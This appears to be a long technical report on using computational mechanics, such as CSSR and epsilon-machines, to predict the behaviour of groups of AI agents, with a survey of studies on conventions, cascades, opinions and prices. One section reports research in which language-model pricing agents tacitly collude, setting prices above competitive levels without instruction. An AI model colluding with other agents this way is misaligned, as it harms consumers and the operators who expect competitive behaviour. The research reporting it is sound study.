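The test needs a threshold, and Shalizi and Shalizi used 0.1% in their trials on the Even Process. A log of 60 events would contain about ten resubmissions. If the reviewer accepted two-thirds of resubmissions on average, all ten would be accepted 1.7% of the time. That is above 0.1%, so the test would not give RS its own group, and the observer would need a longer log to detect the reviewer's rule.

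### How much data it takes

Shalizi and Shalizi tested CSSR on two artificial sources with two symbols each. One is the Even Process, whose 1s come in runs of even length, and the other has seven causal states. The error in the table compares the predicted and true probabilities of ten-symbol sequences, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| Length of record | Even Process: average states found (true number 2) | Error | Seven-state source: average states found | Error |
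|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 5.1 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.19 | 6.6 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 7.2 | 0.06 |

They compared CSSR with a standard method based on *hidden Markov models*, in which hidden states follow one another at random and produce the visible symbols. That method trains models of several sizes and keeps the one that predicts new data best. Even with 10,000 symbols, its errors were 1.15 and 1.40. It would probably have done much better if the candidate models had included the right structure, but an observer of unfamiliar agents rarely knows the structure in advance.

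Shalizi and Shalizi also report a proof that CSSR finds the right states if the record is long enough. The proof requires that a given history has the same probabilities at all times, that there are finitely many causal states, and that the observer examines long enough histories. For the Even Process, these histories must be at least three symbols long.

Estimation takes far more data when the alphabet is larger. With 8 types of event, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 histories of length 4. Seeing each one 100 times takes about 410,000 observations, or 284 days at one event a minute. Even then, comparing two histories would usually miss a difference between 50% and 60% in the probability of a given next event. Computing time is much less of a problem. In the worst case, CSSR takes on the order of 8⁹ steps, about 134 million, which is little work for a modern computer.

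Causal states are easier to estimate when behaviour is regular. The coding and reviewing agents have three types of event, which allow 81 histories of length 4, but only 6 of these occur. An irregular log will contain many histories that occur far fewer than 100 times, even if the observer records for as long as is practical.

The observer also has to choose the maximum length of history. *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025), which builds epsilon-machines from simulations of many agents, uses the *Bayesian information criterion*. This penalises a model for each probability it has to estimate, and the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. With 8 event types and 410,000 observations, going from three events of history to four adds about 25,000 probabilities if every possible history is included. The longer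 history would score better only if it reduced uncertainty about the next event by at least 0.57 bits per event. That is a large reduction for one more event of history, so in practice the criterion would often favour three or fewer.

### Groups of many agents

If two agents each have 8 types of event, there are 64 possible joint events and about 16.8 million possible joint histories of length 4. At one joint event a minute, observing each history 100 times would take about 3,200 years. Nobody can estimate the joint machine of a large group by counting unless the group uses only a tiny fraction of its possible histories.

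One approach is to estimate a separate machine for each agent. Shalizi (2006), in *Optimal Prediction, Model Discovery and Self-Organization*, describes running CSSR separately on every node of a network, such as a group of neurons, and then measuring the mutual information between the nodes' causal states. This filters out noise that is irrelevant to the future, and Shalizi reports much better estimates of shared information than from the raw records.

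The mutual information between two agents' causal states can also miss an obvious connection. Suppose one agent buys or sells on a coin flip and another copies it a minute later. Each agent's record, taken alone, looks like coin flips and has a single causal state. The mutual information between their states is therefore zero, even though the first agent's record perfectly predicts the second agent's next action.

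For systems spread out in space, Shalizi recommends predicting each part from the recent past of its own neighbourhood. If an agent can only buy or sell and reacts only to itself and two others, there are 2³ = 8 joint actions, so the observer again needs about 410,000 observations, however large the whole group is. The observer also has to know, or find out, which two agents matter. If many agents follow the same rule, the observer can pool their records, and 100 agents would supply the data in less than three days. Pooling agents that follow different rules is risky because the observer can mistake the differences between them for memory.

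The observer can also follow a macro-variable, such as the number of agents buying. This requires data only on that variable's histories, but the observer has to check separately whether the variable is closed.

### Agents that respond to inputs

Suppose a monitoring agent is due to receive a status signal every minute, and it sends an alert only if the current signal and the previous one are both missing. If every signal arrives, the agent never sends an alert, and an observer needs no memory to predict its behaviour. If the agent follows the same rule but signals arrive or fail at random, the observer has to remember whether the last signal was missing, which takes 1 bit.

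Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, analyse a device with this rule and introduce a machine that separates a system's own behaviour from its inputs, the *epsilon-transducer*. It puts two joint histories of inputs and outputs into the same causal state if they give the same

P(future outputs | future inputs, past inputs and outputs)

for every possible sequence of future inputs. The monitoring agent's transducer has two causal states, "last signal arrived" and "last signal missing". The inputs affect only how often the agent is in each. Its statistical complexity is therefore 0 bits for one stream of signals and 1 bit for another, and Barnett and Crutchfield use the largest value over all inputs as a measure of the system itself.

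To estimate a transducer, an observer needs a log with varied inputs. If every signal arrived while the log was running, the observer could not use it to distinguish the monitoring agent from one that never sends alerts. Even a complicated input may not be enough to identify the transducer. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a transducer that turns the Even Process into another well-known process, and point out that infinitely many others would do the same.

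When agents interact, each one's output is another's input. Barnett and Crutchfield suggest describing an agent and its environment as two transducers connected in a loop, which model how each responds to the other. The observer could also build one epsilon-machine from the joint log, but it would model their combined behaviour instead.

An example in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* involves a hidden coin. At each step, the agent either tosses the coin again or leaves it alone, then gets a noisy reading of which side is up. If the agent may leave the coin alone indefinitely, the readings can produce infinitely many degrees of confidence about the coin, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many causal states. But if an agent never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, the joint log has only finitely many causal states. The smaller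 model predicts this agent's interactions correctly, but doesn't cover what would happen if the agent left the coin alone for longer.

The same is true of the coding and reviewing agents. The reviewer accepts every resubmission, so the log contains no evidence of how the reviewer would respond to a third attempt, and an operator who needs to know has to submit one.

### Neural networks as estimators

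A table of counts treats each history separately. A neural network trained to predict the next event can also learn from similar histories, so it doesn't need 100 examples of each one. But the network's information about the past is spread over many numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can't read causal states directly from the activations, so they have looked for signs of them there.

Researchers usually work with *belief states*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to a source's hidden states after seeing the symbols so far. Two histories with the same belief state have the same probabilities for what comes next, so they belong to the same causal state. Suppose a source endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and an observer starts without knowing the position in the cycle. After seeing a 1, the observer should assign probability 2/3 to it being the fixed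 1 and 1/3 to it being the random digit. If another 1 follows, this second 1 must be the random digit, so the next symbol will be 0.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a source with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They then used linear regression to estimate the beliefs from the 64 activations in the network's final layer. The estimates closely matched the fractal, even when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the estimates collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

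A second source emitted two random bits and then a third bit that depended on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The true distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95), while differences in next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. Although it was trained only to predict the next symbol, the network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols, much as CSSR does when it makes the transitions consistent.

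Later work examined how networks do this and whether they also do it in harder cases. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer's attention heads, which combine information from different positions, carry out a restricted version of the ideal update in parallel.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues report the result most relevant to groups in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They trained a network on a single stream of symbols that combined five independent three-state sources. A full joint belief state would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 11 dimensions to represent 95% of the variation. For ten such sources, the numbers would be 59,048 and 20, so a network may be able to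 track a group even when its joint histories are too numerous to count.

When the researchers added noise that made the five beliefs depend on one another, the networks still began with the smaller representation, which treats the beliefs as independent, and expanded it only later in training, if at all. A network with too little training might therefore treat interacting agents as independent.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight language models on symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, without training the language models on these sources. For each source, they put 20,000 symbols into the prompt. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. A regression on the activations recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced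 the beliefs at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new beliefs, but random beliefs had no such effect.

These figures are less impressive than they look, partly because Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well. They also found surprisingly high R² values for most kinds of source when they fed the models simplified sequences in which each symbol depended at most on the previous one, so much of a high R² can come from recent symbols alone. The original sequences still scored higher for most sources, and that difference is the evidence for the claim about belief states.

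The evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its choice of words. The variable usually kept its value and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text represented beliefs about the variable with an R² of 0.49. The current value could be identified from the transformer's activations 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

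A control network trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other value reached 0.41 on the same test. So most of the 0.49 came from recognising the eight influences, and only about 0.08 from learning how the variable moved. But the first network's activations also suggest that it had learned the ring, because the true order fitted them best out of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange the eight values in a circle.

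In all these experiments, the researchers knew the source and could calculate the right beliefs, which nobody can do for real agents. A network may still be the best available predictor of a large group, but an observer who wants its causal states has to find them without known beliefs to check against. Balcells and colleagues leave that kind of search to future work.

### What can go wrong, and how to check

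A model can fit a short log very well by memorising chance patterns. Suppose each event is drawn independently from 8 equally likely types, and each of the 4,096 possible four-event histories occurs exactly twice. Estimating uncertainty from a table of what followed each history would give an average of only 0.875 bits per event, although the true figure is 3 bits.

We can check a model by fitting it to one part of the log and scoring its predictions on another. For the coding and reviewing agents, knowing only how common each event is should leave about 1.46 bits of uncertainty per new event. Knowing the last event reduces this to 0.46, and using the four-state machine reduces it to 0.33. If a more complicated machine scores 0.2 bits on the events used to fit it and 0.5 on new ones, it has overfitted the log.

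CSSR can infer too many states. With 8 event types, there are 4,680 histories of up to four events. If CSSR tests each history at a significance level of 0.1%, it will find about five false differences even when the events are independent. Each false difference can create a state, and making the transitions consistent can then create more. Scoring the model on held-out data will show that these states don't improve prediction. Comparing repeated runs of the same agents also helps, because accidental states seldom recur.

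Shuffling the log is another way to check for any memory. It keeps the number of events of each type but destroys their order, so any memory the algorithm finds in a shuffled log is an artefact. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* reports about 1 bit of memory in each of two sources of radio flashes, more than in at least 99% of shuffled records. Its simulations suggest a minimum of about 200 observations for this kind of analysis. That is far fewer than CSSR needed to recover the Even Process reliably, probably because detecting some memory is easier than finding the exact states.

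**Drift and differences between sessions.** A shuffled log can also mislead when behaviour changes between sessions. Suppose an agent trades in 90% of minutes on one day and 10% on the next, and decides each minute independently. In a log that joins the two days, the agent repeats its last choice 82% of the time. Shuffling the whole log removes this effect, which makes it look like memory. Shuffling *within* each day leaves the figure at 82%, which shows that the effect comes from the difference between the days and not from the order of choices within them.

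The radio flashes had this problem. Neither source showed convincing memory within a single observing session. For the source with 39 sessions, the order of the sessions helped with prediction, but for the source with 4, the apparent memory came from differences between sessions. For agents, an observer can also fit separate machines to the first and second halves of the log and test each on the other half. If both predict badly, the agents' behaviour has probably changed, as it may when they learn.

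Very short sessions can instead hide memory. A third source of flashes seemed to have no memory, but the telescope could observe it for only 10 to 15 minutes at a time. When the researchers cut the longer records of the other sources into similarly short pieces, much of the memory they had detected in those sources disappeared. An observer whose agents work in short conversations can run the same test on a long log before concluding that the agents have no memory.

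Two trading agents that never communicate may buy at the same moments because both read a news feed that isn't recorded in the log. A machine built from their joint log could predict them well, even on new data, but an observer unaware of this common cause might wrongly conclude that one agent influences the other.

If the operator can run the group several times with the same news, the observer can pair the first agent's record from one run with the second agent's record from another. Those two agents could not have influenced each other, so any coordination between their records must come from something the runs had in common. If the coordination disappears, the agents within a run may have influenced each other, or something unrecorded may have changed between runs. To test more directly whether an input organises a system, Shalizi suggests replacing it with noise that has similar statistics.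 If the agents still buy together when each gets its own scrambled news feed, the news did not coordinate them.

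## What regularities have been found in groups of interacting AI agents?

Nobody appears to have published an epsilon-machine for a group of language-model agents. Researchers have usually picked a macro-variable themselves, such as the share of agents that use a certain word, and tried to predict it. Most of their agents are copies of a language model that read a short description of their situation and answer with a word, a number, or a yes or no. A researcher can put such an agent in exactly the same situation hundreds of times and count its answers, which is impossible with people.

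### Agreeing on a word

In the *naming game*, two randomly chosen players each pick a word, and both score points if the words match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it with ten letters as the words. Each agent remembered its last five games and didn't know that it belonged to a group. With all four language models tested, the groups always came to agree on one letter. An older mathematical model of the game predicts a similar rise in agreement, and people in laboratory experiments converge too, so consensus isn't unique to language models.

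Some letters won far more often than others, although the older model predicts that every letter should win equally often if no agent has a favourite. A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this imbalance can arise. Agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is no clear preference, but about 56% of the time in their third. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time, whereas agents that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q only 45% of the time. Because this bias depends on the games an agent has already played, asking a new agent for its favourite letter would not reveal it.

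Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the probabilities of agents' responses to every possible memory in a two-word game. After checking that simulations using these probabilities closely matched direct runs, they simulated groups far too large to run with real language models. Outcomes became more predictable as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as group size increased. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

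The winning word also depends on the model. Groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", even though single agents had nearly the same preferences across all four models.

Knowing the individual agents' memories improves prediction. Two Llama 3.1 agents may both have just played M against a partner who played Q, but depending on the game before that, one will play M again 55% of the time and the other 16%. The share of agents using each word therefore probably lacks closure. Like the headcounts in the refugee model, the number of agents with each possible memory does have closure, because the agents are otherwise identical and meet at random. With two words and five remembered games, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories. A list of these counts is much longer than the list of shares researchers plot, but it doesn't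 get longer as the group grows.

A few agents that always use the other word can sometimes overturn a group's agreement. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of the group is enough. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' groups of AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 to 67% (16 agents in 24) with Llama 2. These trials also differed in group size and memory length, so the choice of model may not explain the whole gap. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the share needed varies with group size and settles at a fixed value only in large groups, so a figure from 24 agents may not apply to 24,000.

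### Measuring one agent to predict a thousand

If an agent responds only to what its prompt contains, a researcher should be able to measure one agent and calculate how a whole network will behave. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using political posts on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small open model Mistral 7B. A few agents start by sharing a post. Each time more of an agent's contacts share it, the agent reads how many of them support the post and decides whether to share it too. The macro-variable is the fraction of agents that have shared the post by the end.

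Baumann and Starnini first asked single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of m sharing contacts out of k. This gave them f(m,k), the probability of sharing on one occasion. An agent gets another chance each time m rises, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k)).

For example, an agent might share with probability 0.2 after its first contact and, if it hasn't shared yet, with probability 0.5 after its second. The probability that it has shared after two contacts is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A standard theory of cascades uses these cumulative probabilities, F, to forecast what happens across the whole network.

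The forecasts closely matched full simulations, including the number of initial sharers at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network. Baumann and Starnini expected this because their agents have no memory and receive only the post and two numbers. It is therefore puzzling that a post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than forecast.

Their more useful result is that a forecaster loses information by using only the *fraction* of sharing contacts and averaging over agents with few and many contacts. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 almost never shared a post, but one with 20 out of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, averaging changed the predicted final share by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post.

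Averaging usually overestimated how easily posts spread, but on a sparse network it failed to predict a large cascade of a post supporting gun rights. Agents with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after a single contact had shared it. Baumann and Starnini show that no correction based on the network alone can fix such errors. The full measurement took about two million queries per post, and they tested only one model, one prompt and four posts.

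An agent's position in the network also seems to affect conventions. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) tested committed agents in the best-connected, least-connected and random positions, with 200 runs for each share of committed agents. Baumann and Starnini cite it as finding that far fewer committed agents are needed when they hold the best-connected positions.

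### Better predictions of agents, but not always of groups

Agents that exchange messages in ordinary language are harder to describe with two numbers. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents with different personas. Each group discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement for eight rounds. Some of an agent's contacts were friendly and others unfriendly. El and colleagues ignored the content of the messages and fitted an equation from the physics of magnets:

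P(next opinion is +1) = σ(a × sum of friendly contacts' opinions + b × sum of unfriendly contacts' opinions + g).

Each opinion is +1 or −1, and g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. The function σ converts the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%. For GPT-4o-mini agents discussing political statements, a is 3.00 and b is −0.47. If an agent has no leaning and its only contact agrees with the statement, the agent will agree next with probability 95% when the contact is friendly and 38% when the contact is unfriendly.

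El and colleagues tested the equation on new questions, using a measure on which random guessing would score about 50%. The equation scored 75% to 86% when predicting one round ahead, while a simpler baseline, in which every agent moves towards the group's average opinion, scored 54% to 74%. When predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions, the equation's scores fell to between 61% and 77%, and its lead over the best simple baseline ranged from 13 percentage points to almost zero.

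The equation also predicted the share of groups that would converge, stay split or switch sides, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. It couldn't reliably predict which of these a particular group would do. Repeated runs of the same group often ended differently, so there is probably a limit to how accurately anyone could predict a single group's outcome.

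*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) uses 9,455 of these groups to test whether better predictions of agents lead to better predictions of groups. Some models used only the average opinion and each agent's own record, while others also used the opinions of the agent's contacts. The extra information improved one-round predictions of individuals in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test, by about 0.22 bits per agent per round on new questions. It also reduced the error in the group's average opinion, but by only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the type of network was new as well, the improvement was too uncertain to rely on. Adding agents' past opinions slightly improved predictions of individuals again but did not clearly improve predictions of the group.

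In one case that Itkin picked out afterwards, a model that used contacts' opinions predicted individual agents better than one that ignored interaction, but its error in the average opinion was about three times as large (0.53 against 0.17). The agents were Llama models discussing political statements on a new type of network. A model that takes its own predictions as input carries its mistakes into the next round. Independent mistakes about 32 agents partly cancel out in the average, but a slight shared bias remains and can grow when agents copy one another.

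Itkin then tested 24 new statements, using comparisons fixed in advance. In earlier experiments, past opinions had seemed to improve group forecasts for Qwen agents and worsen them for Gemma agents, but this difference didn't recur in forecasts from the starting opinions. Past opinions did improve forecasts for Qwen after the forecaster had watched three rounds, but a simple two-state model fitted to those rounds still did better than an adjusted version of the model based on contacts.

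### Information that no single agent has

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked whether a group's behaviour contains information that its members don't have separately. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps overshooting, so they do better when they react differently from one another.

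Riedl's macro-variable V is the difference between the total and the target. His main test calculates

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent's guess now; V next),

where the sum runs over the ten agents. A positive result means that V predicts itself better than the separate contributions of the agents would suggest.

This differs from closure, which concerns what all the agents' guesses together add to a forecast based on V. Suppose all ten agents alternate in step between high and low guesses. V's current value then predicts its next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit. Each agent's guess also gives 1 bit about V's next value, so Riedl's score is 1 − 10 = −9. Yet V has closure, because nothing about the agents could improve the forecast. A negative score can therefore result simply from agents duplicating one another.

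Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, which is no more than expected by chance. The evidence comes from the pooled groups, which scored higher overall than shuffled records in all three conditions. The guesses of small sets of agents also carried clear information about the group's next error, but only in the third condition.

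The prompts didn't significantly change how often groups hit the target, so Riedl's evidence that they change how agents coordinate is stronger than the evidence that they make groups more successful. Three other large models gave similar results, while a small Llama model mostly failed to coordinate.

### Prices, test scores and a social network

Studies of prices compare what agents charge with what economic theory predicts competing sellers would charge. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model agents quickly reach prices above this baseline without instructions to collude, and that seemingly harmless phrases in their prompts substantially affect how high the prices go.

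*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. Identical agents set prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when they had access to different data. Collusion also broke down when there were more competitors, or when language models competed against a simpler learning algorithm. It survived when larger and smaller language models were combined, because one led and the other followed. An observer who knows only that the sellers are AI agents would therefore predict prices badly.

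*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) looks for a regularity across teams instead of over time. It covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures on six benchmarks. Working as a team changed performance by between −70% and +80.8%, depending on the task and on how the agents coordinated. The study fits a formula that predicts a team's score from measures such as the underlying model's ability, the number of agents and tools, and how well one agent does alone. The effect of teamwork also differed between model families, so the number of agents by itself is a poor guide to how well a team will perform.

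The largest group is on Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. It finds many of the statistical regularities seen in human networks, along with some differences.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It compares the real network with randomly rewired versions in which each agent keeps the same number of connections, and finds that they differ. Differences in how active the agents are therefore can't explain the whole structure. But neither result is a forecast, and people may be behind some of the accounts. Human networks also have many of the same regularities, so these regularities are weak evidence about language models in particular.

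### What carries over to other models?

A general law can contain a number that depends on the model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) analyses a law that De Marzo, Castellano and García found for agents choosing between two options after seeing everyone else's choice. An agent picks the first option with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is the share of agents choosing that option minus the share choosing the other. The number that depends on the model is β, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority. In a large group, m settles where m = tanh(βm). If β is 1 or less, the only solution is an even split. If β is 1.5, m can settle at about 0.86, with 93% of agents choosing the first option.

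The same equation describes simple magnets, so the form of the law isn't specific to language models. But β can fall as groups grow, because agents find it harder to spot a weak majority in a long list of opinions. Where β drops below 1, the group stops reaching consensus. In the naming game, however, large groups agree more predictably. They probably avoid this problem because each agent only has to read its last few games, however large the group is.

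Very different materials often have the same *critical exponents*, numbers that describe how a system behaves near a sudden change of state. If language models did too, results from one would transfer easily to another. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed agents on a grid and estimated one such exponent as 1.02 for a Llama model, 1.75 for a Phi model and 2.01 for a Mistral model. The standard two-dimensional model of magnets has a value of exactly 1.75, so testing only Phi might have wrongly suggested that agents behave like magnets. In all three models, a built-in preference for one label outweighed the influence of neighbouring agents. The study concludes that agreement in such a group amplifies a single agent's opinion rather than expressing a group judgement.

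The table compares the main results. The second column matters most, because it shows whether a regularity is projectible.

| Regularity | Does it predict new runs? | Does it hold for other models? | Does knowing the agents help? | Was the macro-variable fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Yes, from measured responses | Consensus does, but the winning word varies | Yes, especially their memories | Yes, by the game |
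| Spread of posts | Yes, from measured responses | Only one model tested | Yes, especially their number of contacts | Yes |
| Opinions | Yes for the mix of outcomes, only partly for single groups | The equation does, with different weights | Yes for individuals, less reliably for groups | Average opinion yes, some categories no |
| Guessing game | No forecast tested | Yes for large models, mostly not for a small one | Tested one agent at a time, not all together | Yes, by the task |
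| Prices | Theory predicts the direction of changes | Depends on the mix of sellers | Yes, especially their patience and data | Yes, by economic theory |
| Activity on Moltbook | No forecast tested | Not tested separately | Not tested | Taken from studies of human networks |

El and colleagues defined three regimes, indifference, polarisation and consensus, after collecting their results. They chose the boundaries so that each regime contained the same number of cases for each model and question type. The regimes are useful labels, but these counts can't show that groups naturally fall into three kinds.

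Across these studies, the regularities that hold most widely are those that simple models of interaction already predict, such as consensus from local copying and the existence of tipping points. The AI model, the prompt and the mix of agents determine the details an operator would most want to know, such as which word the agents settle on, how many agents can overturn that choice and how far prices rise.

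### What researchers have yet to test

The studies of words, posts, opinions and guessing don't include the most direct test of closure, which is to forecast new runs from the macro-variable's past and compare the results with forecasts from the full log. Itkin comes close, but all his models simulate every agent separately. These researchers also chose their macro-variables by hand, apart from a check by Riedl with a statistically derived alternative, so a search might find better ones.

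Their agents mostly repeat one small task, on a fixed network or with random partners. None of the forecasts covers agents that work with tools for hours, keep long memories or choose whom to talk to. Even simple model settings have had little attention. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) points out that earlier naming-game studies had not varied the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their answers are. In 7,150 preliminary guessing games, Riedl found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

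The closest work to an epsilon-machine for a group of AI agents comes from ordinary agent-based simulation. *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* describes epsilon-machines as uncommon even in that field. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes using epsilon-machines for sequences over time and diffusion models for snapshots of the whole population.

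*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from the logs of language-model agents and uses them to predict an agent's next step and to warn of failures. These are *directly-follows* machines, which in their simplest form record only which step immediately followed which. A machine this simple would miss the reviewing agent's rule about resubmissions, which appears only in histories of two events.

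Flint and colleagues' stored probabilities might offer a shortcut. An agent's memory, its partner's next word and its own next word determine its new memory. For an agent that remembers five games, the 1,024 full memories and the shorter ones from its first few games could serve as the states of a machine that takes the partner's words as input. Merging all memories that lead to the same future responses would give that agent's epsilon-transducer. For a group of such agents, a researcher could start from the number of agents with each memory and look for a shorter macro-variable that still predicts which word the group will settle on.

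## Do the patterns survive when the parts learn or are replaced?

A forecast fitted to a group of AI agents may soon be out of date, because the people who run such agents keep changing them. They add more of one kind, let them store memories and install new models. In a market of trading programs, four kinds of change could affect a forecast:

- The mix shifts, for instance because the operator adds programs of one type.
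- The programs learn, so each one's behaviour comes to depend on its experience.
- The operator replaces programs with new versions.
- The programs respond to the macro-variable itself, or to a published forecast of it.

Learning and replacement are both forms of *adaptation*, a change in how a part behaves. A shift in the mix of parts can alter the group's behaviour even if no part's program changes.

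### When the mix shifts

In the earlier example, programs are either trading or paused, and each trading program is type a1 or a2, depending on its server. If a1 programs pause with probability 0.1, a2 programs pause with probability 0.3, and the types are equally common, an observer who ignores the type will estimate a pause rate of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. If the operator then sends 90% of programs to the a1 server, the true rate becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12, so among 1,000 trading programs the observer expects 200 pauses but sees about 120. If both types pause with probability 0.2, the rate stays at 0.20 whatever the mix.

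Closure therefore keeps a forecast accurate when the mix of types changes, but not when the rules change. Suppose an update makes both types pause with probability 0.4. The type is still irrelevant, so the macro-variable still has closure, but the observer's forecast is now half the true rate. The observer can keep the coarse-graining and refit one number. If the update changes only the a1 programs, the macro-variable also loses closure.

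Closure also may not hold for types that were missing when the observer checked for it. If every program had always run on the a1 server, knowing the type would have added nothing to the forecast, because the type never varied. The first a2 programs could then make the forecast wrong. Groups built from copies of a single AI model may look closed for the same reason.

An observer who expects the mix to change can track the share of a1 programs, s, and forecast a pause rate of 0.3 − 0.2s. This works for any mix of the two types, as long as they don't influence each other.

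AI agents often influence each other, and when they do, averaging the behavior of uniform groups doesn't predict how a mixed group will behave. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a word. Groups of only Yi agents reached agreement in all 18 settings, and groups of only TinyLlama agents did so in 17 of 18. But when the agents were mixed with Qwen agents, the group with TinyLlama overcame its disagreements and the group with Yi did not. In one group of ten that combined all three models, the eight Qwen and TinyLlama agents settled on "sol" and the two Yi agents on "vel". This happened in every run under three of the rules for deciding which agents interact.

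*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) gives another reason not to extrapolate from uniform groups, where it treats the winning label as a matter of chance. Its mixed groups contain equal numbers of large, medium and small models from one family. Each size has its own label, which fills all 20 slots of each agent's memory at the start. In the trial chosen to represent each family, the group of 24 settled on the large model's label. This is only one trial of 108 per family, but the outcome looks like a steady drift towards one model rather than chance.

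### What computational mechanics can say about a changing process

The standard results about causal states assume that a process is stationary, but *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that a weaker condition is enough. A process is *conditionally stationary* if a given history leads to the same probabilities for the future whenever it occurs. The causal states then stay the same, but how common they are can change over time, and so can the statistical complexity, C.

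An operator starts 1,000 copies of the program that always places an order after resting and otherwise flips a coin. All the copies have just placed an order, so none has just rested. After one minute about half have just rested, after two minutes a quarter, and after three minutes 37.5%. The share eventually settles at one-third. C goes from 0 to 1, 0.81 and 0.95 bits before settling at 0.918, although the program's rule, and therefore its epsilon-machine, stays the same.

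A program that learns can also satisfy this condition, if the observer counts what it has learned as part of its state. Suppose a program starts with one imaginary purchase and one imaginary sale on its record, and at each step buys with a probability equal to the share of purchases on the record. After three real purchases and one real sale, it buys with probability 4/6. The rule that connects its record to its next action stays the same even as its behaviour changes with experience.

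This requires more memory and more data. After n actions, there are n + 1 equally likely totals for the number of purchases, and each gives a different forecast. C is therefore log₂(n + 1), which is about 10 bits after 1,000 actions and 20 bits after a million. An observer who doesn't know the learning rule needs about 100,000 runs, each from a fresh start, to see each of the 1,001 possible totals at step 1,000 a hundred times. Guessing the rule correctly would make nearly all of those runs unnecessary.

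Physicists face a similar problem with *spin glasses*, magnetic materials in which the forces between spins conflict, so no arrangement satisfies all of them. The spins get stuck in one of many temporarily stable arrangements, and moving to another can take geologically long times at low temperatures. A sample's response to a magnetic field therefore depends on its age and history. *What Is a Macrostate?* points out that an observer who knows the current probability of each arrangement doesn't need the history. Tracking the share of a1 programs is the same solution on a much smaller scale.

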